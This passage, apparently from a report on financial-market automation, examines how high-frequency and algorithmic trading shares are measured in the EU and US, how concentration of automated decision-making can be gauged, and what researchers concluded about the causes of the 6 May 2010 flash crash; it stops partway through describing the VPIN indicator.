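Other methods have their own biases. Some researchers look for firms that use colocation, which means placing their computers next to the exchange's, but brokers also do this to get good prices for slow-moving clients. Others look for firms that buy and sell all day while keeping their holdings near zero. This method finds fast market makers but can miss firms with other high-frequency strategies.

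The measured share depended as much on the denominator as on the definition of high-frequency trading. Firms whose main business was high-frequency trading sent 58% of orders but accounted for only 30% of trades, or roughly three times as many orders per trade as everyone else. High-frequency firms revise their prices constantly, so most of their orders never lead to a trade. Their trades were also about a quarter smaller on average.

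Value is the best available guide to what is at stake, since an order cancelled after a tenth of a second usually has far smaller consequences than a completed sale. The number of orders is a better guide to how much activity a human supervisor would have to follow. Both 76% and 24% describe the same 100 stocks in the same month, so someone can argue that machines dominate the market or play down their role by choosing which figure to cite.

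The figures also depended on the sample, because high-frequency trading varied widely between trading venues and was more common in the shares of large companies. A sample with more small companies would probably have produced lower figures.

### The European figures for 2018 and 2019

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has since defined high-frequency trading more precisely. To meet the definition, a trader must use infrastructure designed to reduce delays, such as colocation, and let a system handle individual orders without human intervention. The trader must also send an average of at least two messages a second in one financial instrument, or four a second across all instruments on a venue. Only messages about instruments with a liquid market count. Two messages a second is about 61,000 in a trading day of eight and a half hours.

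*MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (ESMA, 2020) used quarterly totals for 2018 and 2019 from 52 trading venues in 24 countries. High-frequency trading made up around 60% of share trading by volume and 50% to 70% of the volume of orders. ESMA (2021) repeated the 60% figure in its final report, and no newer EU-wide figure appears to be public.

Some of the increase in high-frequency trading from 24% to 60% over six years may well be real, but these figures cannot show how much. The 24% excludes all banks. The 43% from the lifetime definition includes them, so it is a fairer starting point, but it comes from 100 selected stocks and uses a different test of speed.

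A fixed speed threshold also makes the share harder to track over time. As computers and connections improve, more firms send two messages a second, so the measured share rises even if people and programs divide the decisions as before. ESMA asked in 2020 whether a fixed message rate was still a suitable criterion. A threshold relative to the speed of the whole market would avoid this drift, but it could also hide a speed-up across the whole market.

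Unlike in shares, trading without algorithms still made up about 70% of trades in derivatives at the end of 2019, although high-frequency firms placed most of the orders. ESMA attributes this difference to market makers, which quote prices continuously, with most of their quotes never resulting in a trade.

Bond trading was almost entirely non-algorithmic until the spring of 2019. By the third quarter, algorithms other than high-frequency ones accounted for about 80% of it. Traders rarely change their methods that fast across a whole market. A change in how a few large venues or firms classified their trades could produce the same jump, and a careful observer would rule that out before concluding that traders had handed many trading decisions to algorithms.

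Counting firms gives different figures again, and it weights a small broker the same as a global bank. On the largest venues, 42% to 60% of member firms had notified regulators that they used algorithmic trading, compared with fewer than 10% on some regional exchanges.

The venues' data also leave out trades made elsewhere. ESMA's *Call for evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026) describes the growing importance of systematic internalisers, investment firms that trade with clients from their own accounts instead of through an exchange. EU rules on algorithmic trading apply to trading venues, and in 2021 ESMA favoured extending some of those rules to these firms. A count limited to trading venues will miss more of the market if this business keeps growing.

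### The 60% estimate for US shares

A figure of 60% or more is also quoted for US shares, usually as the proportion of trading done by algorithms or high-frequency firms, but it has a much weaker basis. In its 2010 concept release on market structure, the SEC noted that estimates of high-frequency trading were typically 50% of share volume or higher. It cited press articles, one of which gave 60%, rather than its own count. A decade later, SEC staff described the use of algorithms in trading as "pervasive", which is probably true but is not a measurement.

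No official count behind the 60% figure or the higher ones appears to be public. The 60% figure matches ESMA's result for European shares, but the match doesn't confirm either figure, because the American one has no stated definition or denominator. The futures data deserve much more weight because they cover every trade on the exchanges concerned and use a written, though broad, definition of automation.

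The good figures are also old. As of December 2026, the latest official figures appear to be from 2018 for US futures and 2019 for European shares. People have measured automation for longer in trading than in any other field, yet even there, anyone relying on published figures would learn of a change years after it happened.

### Separate fields for choosing and executing

EU regulators already receive data that could support a better measure. When an investment firm completes a trade, it must report the details to its national regulator. Field 57 of the report identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and field 59 identifies the one that decided how to execute the trade, for example by choosing the venue.

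The purpose is to catch market abuse. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) states that a person or an algorithm may be responsible for manipulation at either stage, so regulators need to be able to identify both. A companion rule, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), also distinguishes algorithms that determine what to buy or sell from those that execute orders.

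The two fields distinguish cases that a single label combines. The table compares the fields with CME's tag, treating each trade as if it fell under both systems.

| Who does what | CME tag | Field 57: investment decision | Field 59: execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A portfolio manager chooses, an algorithm executes | Automated | Person | Algorithm |
| A program chooses, an algorithm executes | Automated | Algorithm | Algorithm |
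| A program chooses, a trader enters the order by hand | Manual | Algorithm | Person |
| A client chooses and dictates every detail, a trader enters the order by hand | Manual | Empty | "NORE" |

A regulator could use these reports to calculate the share of trades chosen by algorithms and the share executed by them, weighting both by value. Even if an algorithm split a portfolio manager's sale into hundreds of small trades, every report would identify the manager in field 57, so the decision to sell would no longer look automated.

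Field 57 has a large gap, however. Under the version of the rule in the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, a firm fills it in only when it trades for itself or when a client has authorised it to choose investments on the client's behalf. If the client makes the choice, the field stays empty, whether a person or a program decided. ESMA guidance (2016) treats fund management companies that send orders to a broker as clients in this sense, so the broker's report doesn't show whether a person or a model at the fund picked the stock. Such funds hold much of people's retirement savings, so the gap covers some of the most consequential choices.

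Execution has better coverage. The ESMA guidelines reproduced in Better Regulation's *Block 5* (2016) require firms to complete field 59 in every report, entering "NORE" if the client or someone else outside the firm decided how to execute the trade.

Each of the two fields can record only one person or algorithm, so neither can show that a decision was mixed. When a person and an algorithm both contribute to the execution, the firm must decide which was primarily responsible, using criteria that it sets in advance and applies consistently. Two firms that trade in the same way could adopt different criteria and report opposite answers, so a total across many firms would partly reflect their internal policies.

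Transaction reports also don't show how much a decision relied on a model's advice. Under ESMA's guidance, a recommendation is not an investment decision, so if a model proposes every trade and a portfolio manager approves them all, the firm can reasonably name the manager in field 57. That correctly records legal responsibility, and regulators looking for market abuse need to know whom to question. But the report would look the same whether the manager studies each proposal or approves them without review. To tell the difference, a regulator would also need the firm's internal records of how often its managers reject or change the model's proposals.

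The EU is extending this kind of record to crypto-assets. Under the European Commission's *RTS on record keeping* (2025), companies that trade crypto-assets for themselves or under a client's mandate must also identify the person or algorithm behind each investment decision. For ordinary securities, ESMA's *Final Report On RTS 22 on transaction data reporting under Art. 26* (2025) deals with revisions to the reporting standard, and ESMA has separately asked how to combine that standard with other reporting systems. Firms have long complained about the cost of such reporting, and a field that regulators use only for investigations is an obvious one to cut.

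ESMA has received the transaction reports since 2022 and used them in 2026 to divide share trading by venue and trading method. It could use the same reports to divide trading by decision-maker. The result would be most reliable for execution and for firms that trade with their own money.

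## How few firms make the automated decisions

Even an accurate delegation share does not show who controls the software. Two markets could each be 70% automated, with twenty firms running the programs in one and only two in the other. In the second market, a fault at one firm, or its owner's decision to stop trading, could remove half of the automated activity at once. The expert who imagined everybody delegating to tools from the same two companies was worried about this kind of concentration.

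### The concentration index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To calculate it, they square each firm's percentage share of a market and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here the market is the set of automated decisions. With 20 equal firms, each has 5% and the index is 20 × 5² = 500. With two equal firms, it is 2 × 50² = 5,000, and with a single firm it reaches its maximum of 10,000. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms, so a market with one firm at 50% and ten at 5% each scores 2,750. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) calls the effective number of providers. For this eleven-firm market, it is 3.6.

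US competition authorities use the index to assess mergers. According to *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026), the authorities' 2010 guidelines called a market highly concentrated if its index was above 2,500, and the 2023 guidelines lowered the main threshold to 1,800. Both thresholds concern competition, so they are only a rough guide to how concentrated control over decisions is. The index also depends on who counts as one owner. In the same paper, grouping one crypto token's accounts by owner raised the index of its holdings from 135 to 562.

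### Twenty firms with one model

If each trading model has a 5% chance of misreading a piece of news and selling when it should not, then on average 5% of the market will make that mistake, whoever owns the models. But the chance that much of the market makes it at once depends greatly on who owns them.

| Market | HHI by firm | Chance that at least half the market errs | Chance that the whole market errs |
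|---|---|---|---|
| 20 equal firms, separate models | 500 | About 1 in 90 million | Practically zero |
| 2 equal firms, separate models | 5,000 | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| 20 equal firms, one vendor's model | 500 | 5% | 5% |

When the vendor's model is wrong, all 20 firms sell together, as a single firm would. The index stays at 500 because it counts owners. A simple adjustment takes the shared error into account:

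Adjusted index = HHI + ρ × (10,000 − HHI)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two firms' errors, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. The result is the index that a market of independent firms would have if its total error varied as much. For 20 equal firms, it is 500 when ρ is 0, 5,250 when ρ is 0.5 and 10,000 when ρ is 1. By this measure, 20 firms with a ρ of 0.5 are slightly riskier than two equal independent firms, whose index is 5,000. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises a theory in which ρ is 1 for institutions that share a model. The true figure is probably lower, because firms may give the model different data, set their own limits or overrule it.

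Sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a sudden failure. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that compete to hire people, each using either its own judgment or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Each firm can be better off choosing the algorithm, even though the two are worse off overall when both adopt it. The second firm to hire then takes the next name on the same list, without a fresh judgment that might correct the list's mistakes.

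Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of shared algorithms, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). He and Hedden conclude that the common objections either fail or are not decisive, and they doubt that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that every institution will reject the same person. Their argument concerns fields such as hiring, lending and criminal justice, and it is less reassuring about markets. One lender's refusal need not affect another lender's decision, but every sale in a market can push down the price to which other traders respond, as it did in 1987. Price changes can also lead traders to make different choices. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), shippers using language models crowded into the same choices on the first day, but whether they continued to do so depended on how the market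 was organised.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured concentration in the fastest share trading. They studied latency arbitrage, trading on a price that has just gone out of date. If a program is offering shares at £10.00 when news makes them worth £10.02, its owner rushes to cancel the offer while other firms rush to buy, and the first message the exchange processes wins.

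Ordinary market data omit failed attempts to trade or cancel an order, so researchers could not see when traders had raced each other. The FCA, the British financial regulator, used its legal powers to obtain all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including replies to failed attempts, such as "too late to cancel". The data covered the FTSE 350, an index of the largest British companies, over 43 trading days from August to October 2015, and contained about 2.2 billion messages, timed to the microsecond (a millionth of a second).

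Aquilina and colleagues counted a cluster of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

1. At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
2. Either all of them tried to take the offer, or some tried to take it and others to cancel it.
3. At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
4. They acted at the same time.

For the fourth condition, the economists counted two messages as simultaneous if the second participant could not have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message, and the fastest traders needed at least 29 more to respond to the result. If the second message arrived sooner than that, its sender must have been responding to something else, presumably the same news as the first sender. This cutoff varied with the exchange's actual processing time, up to 500 microseconds.

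The average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would fall within even the longest window. The races in an average share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day, yet races accounted for about 22% of the value traded in FTSE 100 shares. Under the loosest definition of a race, which used a three-millisecond window, they accounted for 44%. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds.

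People cannot compete at that speed, so the delegation share for racing is effectively 100%, but concentration still varies. The top six firms won 82% of FTSE 100 races. The leading firm won 21%, the next two won 18% and 15%, and the other three won about 9% each. These win shares imply an index of roughly 1,300, equivalent to just under eight firms with equal shares. The same six firms were also the first to fail in about 85% of races. A high-frequency trading executive told one of the economists that seven firms were in the "lead lap" in the United States at around that time.

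Six firms win 82% of races, but the concentration index is 1,300, below both American thresholds for high concentration. Measured concentration also depends on which decision is counted. The top six did about 80% of the taking in races but had posted only 42% of the offers that someone took. Their strategies differed, with four taking about five times as much as they provided and the other two providing more than they took.

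The average race was worth only about £2, and around a fifth of races lost money for the winner. But race profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading, or £42 per £1 million traded, and to £53 per £1 million of trading outside races. Aquilina and colleagues call this a tax, because anyone who offers to trade has to charge enough to cover losses to faster firms. They estimate that eliminating the races would reduce the cost of an immediate trade by 17%. They estimate the total at stake to be about £60 million a year in British shares and $5 billion worldwide (between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion). The worldwide figure is much less certain, because they extrapolated it from nine weeks on one exchange.

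Races happen because the exchange processes messages one at a time in order of arrival. Sixty equally fast firms would still race, so this cost does not directly measure the harm from concentration. Concentration affects who collects the money, and the few firms that collect it have a strong incentive to defend the rules that produce it.

### Large accounts in US futures

Haynes and Roberts reported figures on automation in US futures trading and also counted large-volume accounts. They considered an account large on any day when it contributed at least 0.5% of a contract's volume. The table compares November 2014 to October 2016 with the following two years.

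| Futures contract | Large accounts | Share of volume, all large accounts | Share of volume, large accounts' automated trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 626 → 428 | 48.5% → 59.9% | 33.7% → 50.4% |
| Silver | 709 → 505 | 58.0% → 64.3% | 35.9% → 49.5% |
| Crude oil | 388 → 293 | 50.9% → 60.4% | 42.1% → 53.8% |
| 10-year Treasury note | 702 → 622 | 51.4% → 56.7% | 46.5% → 52.4% |
| E-mini S&P 500 | 423 → 424 | 54.8% → 56.5% | 50.8% → 52.7% |

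The number of large accounts fell by 32% in gold and 29% in silver, while their share of trading rose. This suggests growing concentration, but the count alone is weak evidence for it. An account that passed the threshold on one day in two years counts the same as one that passed it every day, so the number can fall because occasional large traders left, with no change among the largest traders. The threshold also rises with trading volume. Silver volume grew by about half between the two periods, so an account needed to trade more contracts to qualify. Gold volume fell slightly, so the decline there is harder to explain this way.

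The count includes manual as well as automated traders, and it measures accounts rather than firms. One company may own several accounts, and merging them would lower the count without changing who makes the decisions. The figures also omit each account's share, so they can't be used to calculate a concentration index or to tell whether a few of the 428 large gold accounts dominate the market.

### American retail orders

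U.S. brokers usually send individual investors' orders to wholesalers, which are trading firms that fill the orders themselves instead of sending them to an exchange. Dyhrberg, Shkilko and Werner (2023), in *The Retail Execution Quality Landscape*, used the monthly reports that the SEC requires from wholesalers. From 2019 to 2022, two wholesalers, Citadel Securities and Virtu Financial, handled 71% of retail volume in the sample. Even if their shares were equal, the two would contribute about 2,520 to the index, nearly twice the total for the London races.

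Customers do not seem to have paid more as a result. The two largest wholesalers charged the least, apparently because of their scale, and brokers sent more business to wholesalers that had offered low costs. A new entrant, Jane Street, won over 12% of retail volume within months, but costs did not fall in response. In a later version of the paper, Dyhrberg and colleagues report that costs rose as trading spread across more firms and the savings from scale shrank. These findings are a good argument against breaking up the wholesalers to save investors money, but they do not cover what would happen to retail orders if the software of one of the two largest failed.

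More recent figures are less complete. Citadel Securities' *Equities* page ranks the firm first for retail orders and puts its share of all US equity volume at over 23%. The firm's president put its retail share at 35% to 40% in an undated talk published by ICE, which owns the New York Stock Exchange. Individual brokers can divide their orders very differently. In a JPMorgan broker's report for the second quarter of 2026, published by FINRA (2026), the industry's self-regulator, about 25% of orders in one category went to G1 Execution Services, 14% to Virtu and 11% to Citadel Securities.

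Payments from wholesalers to brokers provide another measure. In Global Trading's *Payments for US retail flow reach record high* (2025), five trading firms made 87% of the payments in the sample. But two of them paid only for options orders and Virtu paid only for share orders, so the figure combines markets with different competitors. The wholesalers' monthly reports, which anyone can use, are a better basis for a current index.

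### Government bonds

There is much less evidence on government bonds. In the CFTC's count, the number of large accounts fell by 11% in 10-year Treasury futures and by 12% in 5-year futures, from 1,102 to 965. But these are contracts on bonds, and the bonds themselves trade elsewhere. *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*, an article in The DESK on the SEC staff's 2020 review, noted that CME Group could see most trading in both Treasury bonds and their futures after buying a bond trading business in 2018, but that no single regulator could.

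No recent official count of the firms behind automated Treasury trading appears to be public. Paterakis (2026), in *Supersize me*, used company filings to show that five US banks were winning a growing share of the derivatives business of American funds and insurers. Those derivatives are privately negotiated contracts, so the finding is little evidence of who runs the programs that trade bonds.

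### What regulators can observe

Concentrated ownership, similar strategies and common suppliers can each occur without the others. In the London races, a few firms dominated, but they used at least two different strategies. In 1987, many institutions followed much the same selling rule. Twenty firms with different owners and strategies could still all trade on the same wrong price if they relied on one company's data.

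Ownership is the easiest to observe today. Regulators can get order records that identify firms, as the FCA did in London, then group accounts by owner and calculate a concentration index. The main obstacle is that a firm may trade in several markets with different regulators, so each regulator sees only part of its business.

Regulators can partly detect similar strategies by checking whether firms buy and sell at the same times. But two programs can trade differently for years and still contain the same instruction to sell after a 10% fall. An estimate of ρ based on their past trades would then be far too low for a crisis.

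Trading records do not show which firms share a supplier. CME's tag records whether an order was automated, and the EU's reporting fields identify an algorithm within a firm, but neither identifies the vendor that built it. Shared suppliers can also make a market look less concentrated. Exegy's *SEC Algo Trading Report Notes Signum* advertises a service that sells ready-made predictive signals to trading firms, and quotes SEC staff comparing it with the tools of some of the fastest traders. Such a product can help smaller firms compete, which lowers the concentration index calculated by firm, while making more of them dependent on the same predictions.

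To measure this dependence, a regulator would have to ask each firm which outside models and data it uses for which decisions, and weight the answers by the value traded. Counting vendors may not be enough, because two trading vendors could share a base model or training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the hypothesis that systems built by different organisations exclude the same people when they share these components. A contract also does not show how much a firm relies on what it buys. A more direct test would be to run the firms' programs on the same simulated price fall and compare the orders they send.

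## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, trading programs with many owners faced the same sudden fall in prices. US share indices dropped 5% to 6% in under five minutes, leaving them 9% to 10% below their opening levels. They recovered most of the sudden drop in the next twenty minutes. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down about 1,000 points. No news explained the fall or the recovery. CFTC and SEC staff reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report that October, and researchers have argued about its explanation ever since.

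### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Prices had been falling all day amid worries about European government debt, and the order book was thinner than usual. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company that the joint report did not name, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a further fall. The E-mini is an S&P 500 futures contract that trades only on CME Group's electronic platform. People at the company decided to sell, and an execution algorithm carried out the sale. Its only rule was to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

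The same company had sold a similar number of contracts within the previous year. That time, people entered some orders by hand and left the rest to several algorithms that used price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes for the same number on 6 May.

High-frequency traders and index arbitrageurs were among the first buyers. The arbitrageurs passed the selling pressure on to the stock market, as in 1987. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had just bought. Few slower investors wanted them, so the high-frequency traders increasingly traded with each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all volume, but their net holdings rose by only about 200. The joint report calls this "hot-potato" trading.

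By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, worth about $57 million, which was less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), CME Group's chairman, told the Senate Banking Committee that several participants sold 1,100 contracts between them in the last half-second before the exchange's software paused trading. The price fell by 12.75 points, or more than 1%, and the spread widened from its usual 0.25 points to 6.5. During the five-second pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no orders could trade.

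An auction set a new price at 2:45:33, and the E-mini soon began to rise. The sell program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, while the price was going up.

Many individual shares had their worst minutes after the futures had begun to recover. Some firms had set their systems to stop trading when prices moved unusually far, so that people could check what was happening. Meanwhile, stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a share once its price drops to a chosen level, kept adding to the sales. When ordinary buy orders ran out, the sales went through at stub quotes. These were absurd prices, such as one cent, that market makers posted to meet a duty to quote and did not expect to trade at. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were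 back at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share.

Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges and FINRA cancelled these trades, using a 60% threshold they chose after the event. An investor who had sold at 55% below the 2:40 price therefore did not get the shares back. Completed trades are usually final, so this was an unusual case of people undoing automated decisions in bulk.

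By 3:08, most prices were close to their levels before the drop. The E-mini closed about 3% lower, although its high and low for the day were almost 10% apart. A volatility measure based on closing prices, like the one in the CFTC staff study of automation, would have reflected the day's 3% loss but not the crash itself.

### Why the program sold faster and faster

Traders commonly link sales to volume to limit their effect on the price, because a sale of 900 contracts matters less when 10,000 are trading than when 1,000 are. This works as long as high volume means that many investors want to buy. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that the program's sales raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, adds that hot-potato trading also sped up the program's sales, because a contract counts towards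 volume every time it changes hands.

Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute throughout. The algorithm sells 9% of that, or 900 contracts, in the next minute. If the buyers keep them, total volume for that minute is 10,900, and the algorithm sells 981 in the minute after.

Now suppose that a fast firm buys the 900 contracts and resells them to another fast firm, and so on, until each contract has changed hands five times within the minute. The 900 contracts add 4,500 to the volume, which reaches 14,500, so the algorithm next sells 1,305. Its sales have risen by 45% in a minute, although no new investor has arrived. In general:

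Next minute's volume = other trading + 0.09 × *r* × this minute's volume

Here *r* is the number of times each contract from the program changes hands within a minute. The table shows what happens if *r* stays the same and other trading stays at 10,000.

| Times each contract changes hands | Level that sales per minute approach | Minutes to sell 75,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 989 | 76 |
| 5 | 1,636 | 47 |
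| 10 | 9,000 | 16 |

If each contract changes hands 12 times or more, there is no upper limit, and sales grow every minute until the order is complete.

The real market was more complicated, and volume also rose because frightened investors were selling. But the program sold about five times as fast as the same rule would have earlier that week. In the trading records analysed in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), about 5,900 contracts a minute changed hands on an average day from 3 to 5 May. At that pace, the rule would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and needed well over two hours to finish. In the 13 minutes before the pause, the program sold about 2,600 a minute.

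A person watching the order book could have noticed that high volume no longer meant many buyers. A slightly better program could also have caught the problem, since a minimum price would have been enough to stop the sales. Both of the company's large sales relied on algorithms, so a count of automated trades would have shown little of what had changed between them.

### What the high-frequency traders did

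Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records that identified the accounts on both sides of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. More than 15,000 accounts traded during those four days. E-mini traders have no official categories such as "market maker", so the economists sorted accounts by how they traded.

An account counted as an intermediary if it bought and sold throughout the day without building up a large position. It had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three days from 3 to 5 May, and its end-of-day net position had to average no more than 5% of its volume. Its holdings also had to stay close to that closing position from minute to minute. The study classified the 16 busiest intermediaries as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. It used only those three days to classify accounts, so an intermediary that traded unusually during the crash kept its category.

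| Category | How the study identified it | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | The 16 busiest intermediaries | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market makers | All other intermediaries | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | Net purchases of at least 15% of their own volume | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | Net sales of at least 15% of their own volume | 12.1% | 10.0% |
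| Opportunistic traders | Everyone else who traded ten contracts or more | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small traders | Fewer than ten contracts in the day | 0.5% | 0.3% |

On all four days, the high-frequency traders as a group never held a net position much above 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never exceeded 1,500. During the 13 minutes before the pause, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 contracts more than fundamental buyers bought. The high-frequency traders and market makers could hold only a small part of that. Opportunistic traders bought most of it, and many of them were probably selling shares at the same time to offset their purchases. Kyle concludes that the high-frequency traders' positions were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

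The economists compared second-by-second changes in intermediaries' holdings with changes in the price to find out whether the intermediaries changed their behaviour during the crash. Outside the crash, when the price rose by one tick (0.25 points), the high-frequency traders typically bought about 31 contracts within the same second, and the market makers sold about 15. When the price fell, the high-frequency traders sold and the market makers bought. During the crash, the market makers almost stopped responding within the same second and reacted several seconds later instead. The high-frequency traders' response did not change significantly while prices fell.

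That result is less reassuring than it may sound, because the same strategy that does little harm when there are many buyers can push prices down further when few remain. The high-frequency traders' normal strategy was often to buy just before the price rose and sell just before it fell. From 3 to 5 May, they accounted for 34% of purchases that took an existing offer, but for 58% of the last 100 contracts bought before the price moved up. This resembles how the winners of the London races traded.

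In *The Flash Crash*, an earlier version of the study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The published version reports only that these traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause and that this coincided with further large price falls.

The test was also imprecise because the fall lasted only 13 minutes. Judging by the published estimates, the high-frequency traders' same-second response could have become roughly 40% weaker or stronger without the difference being statistically significant. The order book emptied partly because traders cancelled buy orders or stopped placing them, but the records covered only completed trades and did not show who did so.

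### The argument over the cause

In a June 2010 survey cited in slides by Kirilenko and colleagues, more than 80% of financial advisers to retail investors blamed computers and high-frequency trading. The joint report instead emphasised one large sale in an already nervous market.

The program sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts before the pause, roughly equal to the 34,000 by which fundamental sales exceeded fundamental purchases in that time. It was responsible for only about a tenth of total volume, but this doesn't show that the report gave it too much weight, because total volume includes every resale of the same contract. Without the program, long-term buyers and sellers might have come close to balancing, though other people would also have traded differently if the price had been higher.

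The period after the pause is harder to explain using the report's account. The program sold its last 40,000 contracts in about half the time it had taken to sell the earlier ones, yet the price rose. Heavy selling was therefore not enough to make the market fall. The supply of buyers mattered at least as much, and a full explanation must include why they left and then returned.

In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen offer a theory of the crash based on a breakdown in arbitrage. Arbitrageurs normally keep prices aligned across trading venues, so someone selling futures in Chicago indirectly reaches buyers of shares in New York. If arbitrage breaks down, the seller has to rely on the buyers on one venue. In a summary for INSEAD Knowledge, Menkveld and Yueshen report that share prices stopped matching across venues just before the crash,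 and that the first stocks affected were also the first to crash. This order of events supports their theory, but they call the evidence only suggestive. A common cause, such as fast trading firms switching off their programs, could have produced both the misaligned prices and the crash.

Their account still gives the sell program a role. Using Waddell & Reed's trading data, they found that half of its sell orders were market orders and half were limit orders. This contradicts the market data company Nanex, which had argued that the program never sent orders that would trade immediately. Madhavan (2012), in research summarised by the CFA Institute, also found that fragmentation across trading venues helps explain the extreme price moves.

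In 2015, the CFTC and the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader based in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the charges, he repeatedly placed large sell orders above the market price to make other traders expect heavy selling. The economist Terrence Hendershott suggested in an affidavit that the resulting imbalance of orders may have contributed to the crash.

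Aldrich and colleagues examined the E-mini order book millisecond by millisecond, down to the tenth-best price on each side. In the hour before the crash, sell orders piled up, but only far from the current price, which fits the allegation about what Sarao did. On the days they sampled, however, imbalances that far from the current price had little or no connection with later price movements, so they consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. They concede that some programs may have reacted to distant orders and driven slower traders away, which nobody can rule out without knowing how those programs worked.

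Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. His plea established that he broke the law, but it is weak evidence that he caused the crash. He traded in a similar way on many days when the market did not collapse.

The reason for the recovery is also uncertain. The joint report attributes it to the five-second pause, and the timing is striking. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, began arriving late at about the moment the crash started. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have stayed away because they could not trust the data, then returned once they knew it was late. Aldrich and colleagues describe this idea as preliminary, and the delays could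 equally have resulted from the frantic trading.

The evidence best supports the joint report's basic account of a large sale, without a price limit, in a market that was losing its buyers. The evidence on why the buyers left is much weaker. As Aldrich and colleagues point out, nobody can rerun the afternoon without the selling program or inspect the code of everyone who was trading.

### What the data showed on 5 May

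No official figure exists for the automated share of E-mini trading that week, because CME Group did not require its manual-or-automated label until 2011. The closest substitute is high-frequency traders' share of volume, which averaged 34.2% over the three days before the crash and fell to 28.6% on the day itself. Three days are too few to show a trend, but these figures don't suggest that automation jumped before the crash.

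The high-frequency traders' share fell because everyone else's trading grew faster than theirs. Their own volume rose from about 820,000 contracts a day from 3 to 5 May to about 1.46 million on 6 May. The share leaves out much automated trading, including the sell program itself, which is classed with the fundamental sellers.

Market concentration would not have given a warning either. Even if one firm had owned all 16 high-frequency accounts, they would have added fewer than 1,200 points to the concentration index, well below the American thresholds for a highly concentrated market. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that volatility from 3 to 5 May was not unusual compared with the years from 2004 to 2013.

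On 5 May, a regulator with the exchange's account records could have calculated that the intermediaries in the E-mini never held more than about 6,000 contracts between them. The joint report notes that traders had carried out two sell programs of at least 75,000 contracts in a single day during the previous year. Comparing the two numbers would have warned the regulator that the market depended on other buyers arriving quickly. It would not have shown when a crash would come, since the earlier programs had passed without one. Only the seller and perhaps its broker knew the most useful fact, that the next large program would ignore the price.

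Aldrich and colleagues propose a different indicator, the ratio of fast traders who take existing orders to slower traders who trade on their estimate of what shares are worth. In their simulation, the probability of a flash crash depends on this ratio. The idea is plausible, but the model was built to reproduce one crash and still has to predict others.

### VPIN, a proposed early warning

The economists David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara believed they had found a measure that gave warning of the crash hours ahead, which they called the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading, or VPIN. It is based on the risk market makers take when they trade with people who know more than they do. Better-informed traders tend to buy before good news and sell before bad, so their orders are mostly on the same side. If orders become very one-sided, market makers may expect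 losses and withdraw, leaving other traders with nobody to trade with.

The original calculation has four steps:

1. Divide trading into one-minute bars. If the price rose during a bar, count all its contracts as purchases, and if it fell, count them all as sales. If it did not change, use the previous bar's label.
2. Collect the contracts, in order, into buckets of 40,000, about a fiftieth of an average day's volume.
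3. For each bucket, take the difference between purchases and sales, ignore its sign, and divide by 40,000.
4. Average the results, typically over the latest 50 buckets.

As a formula:

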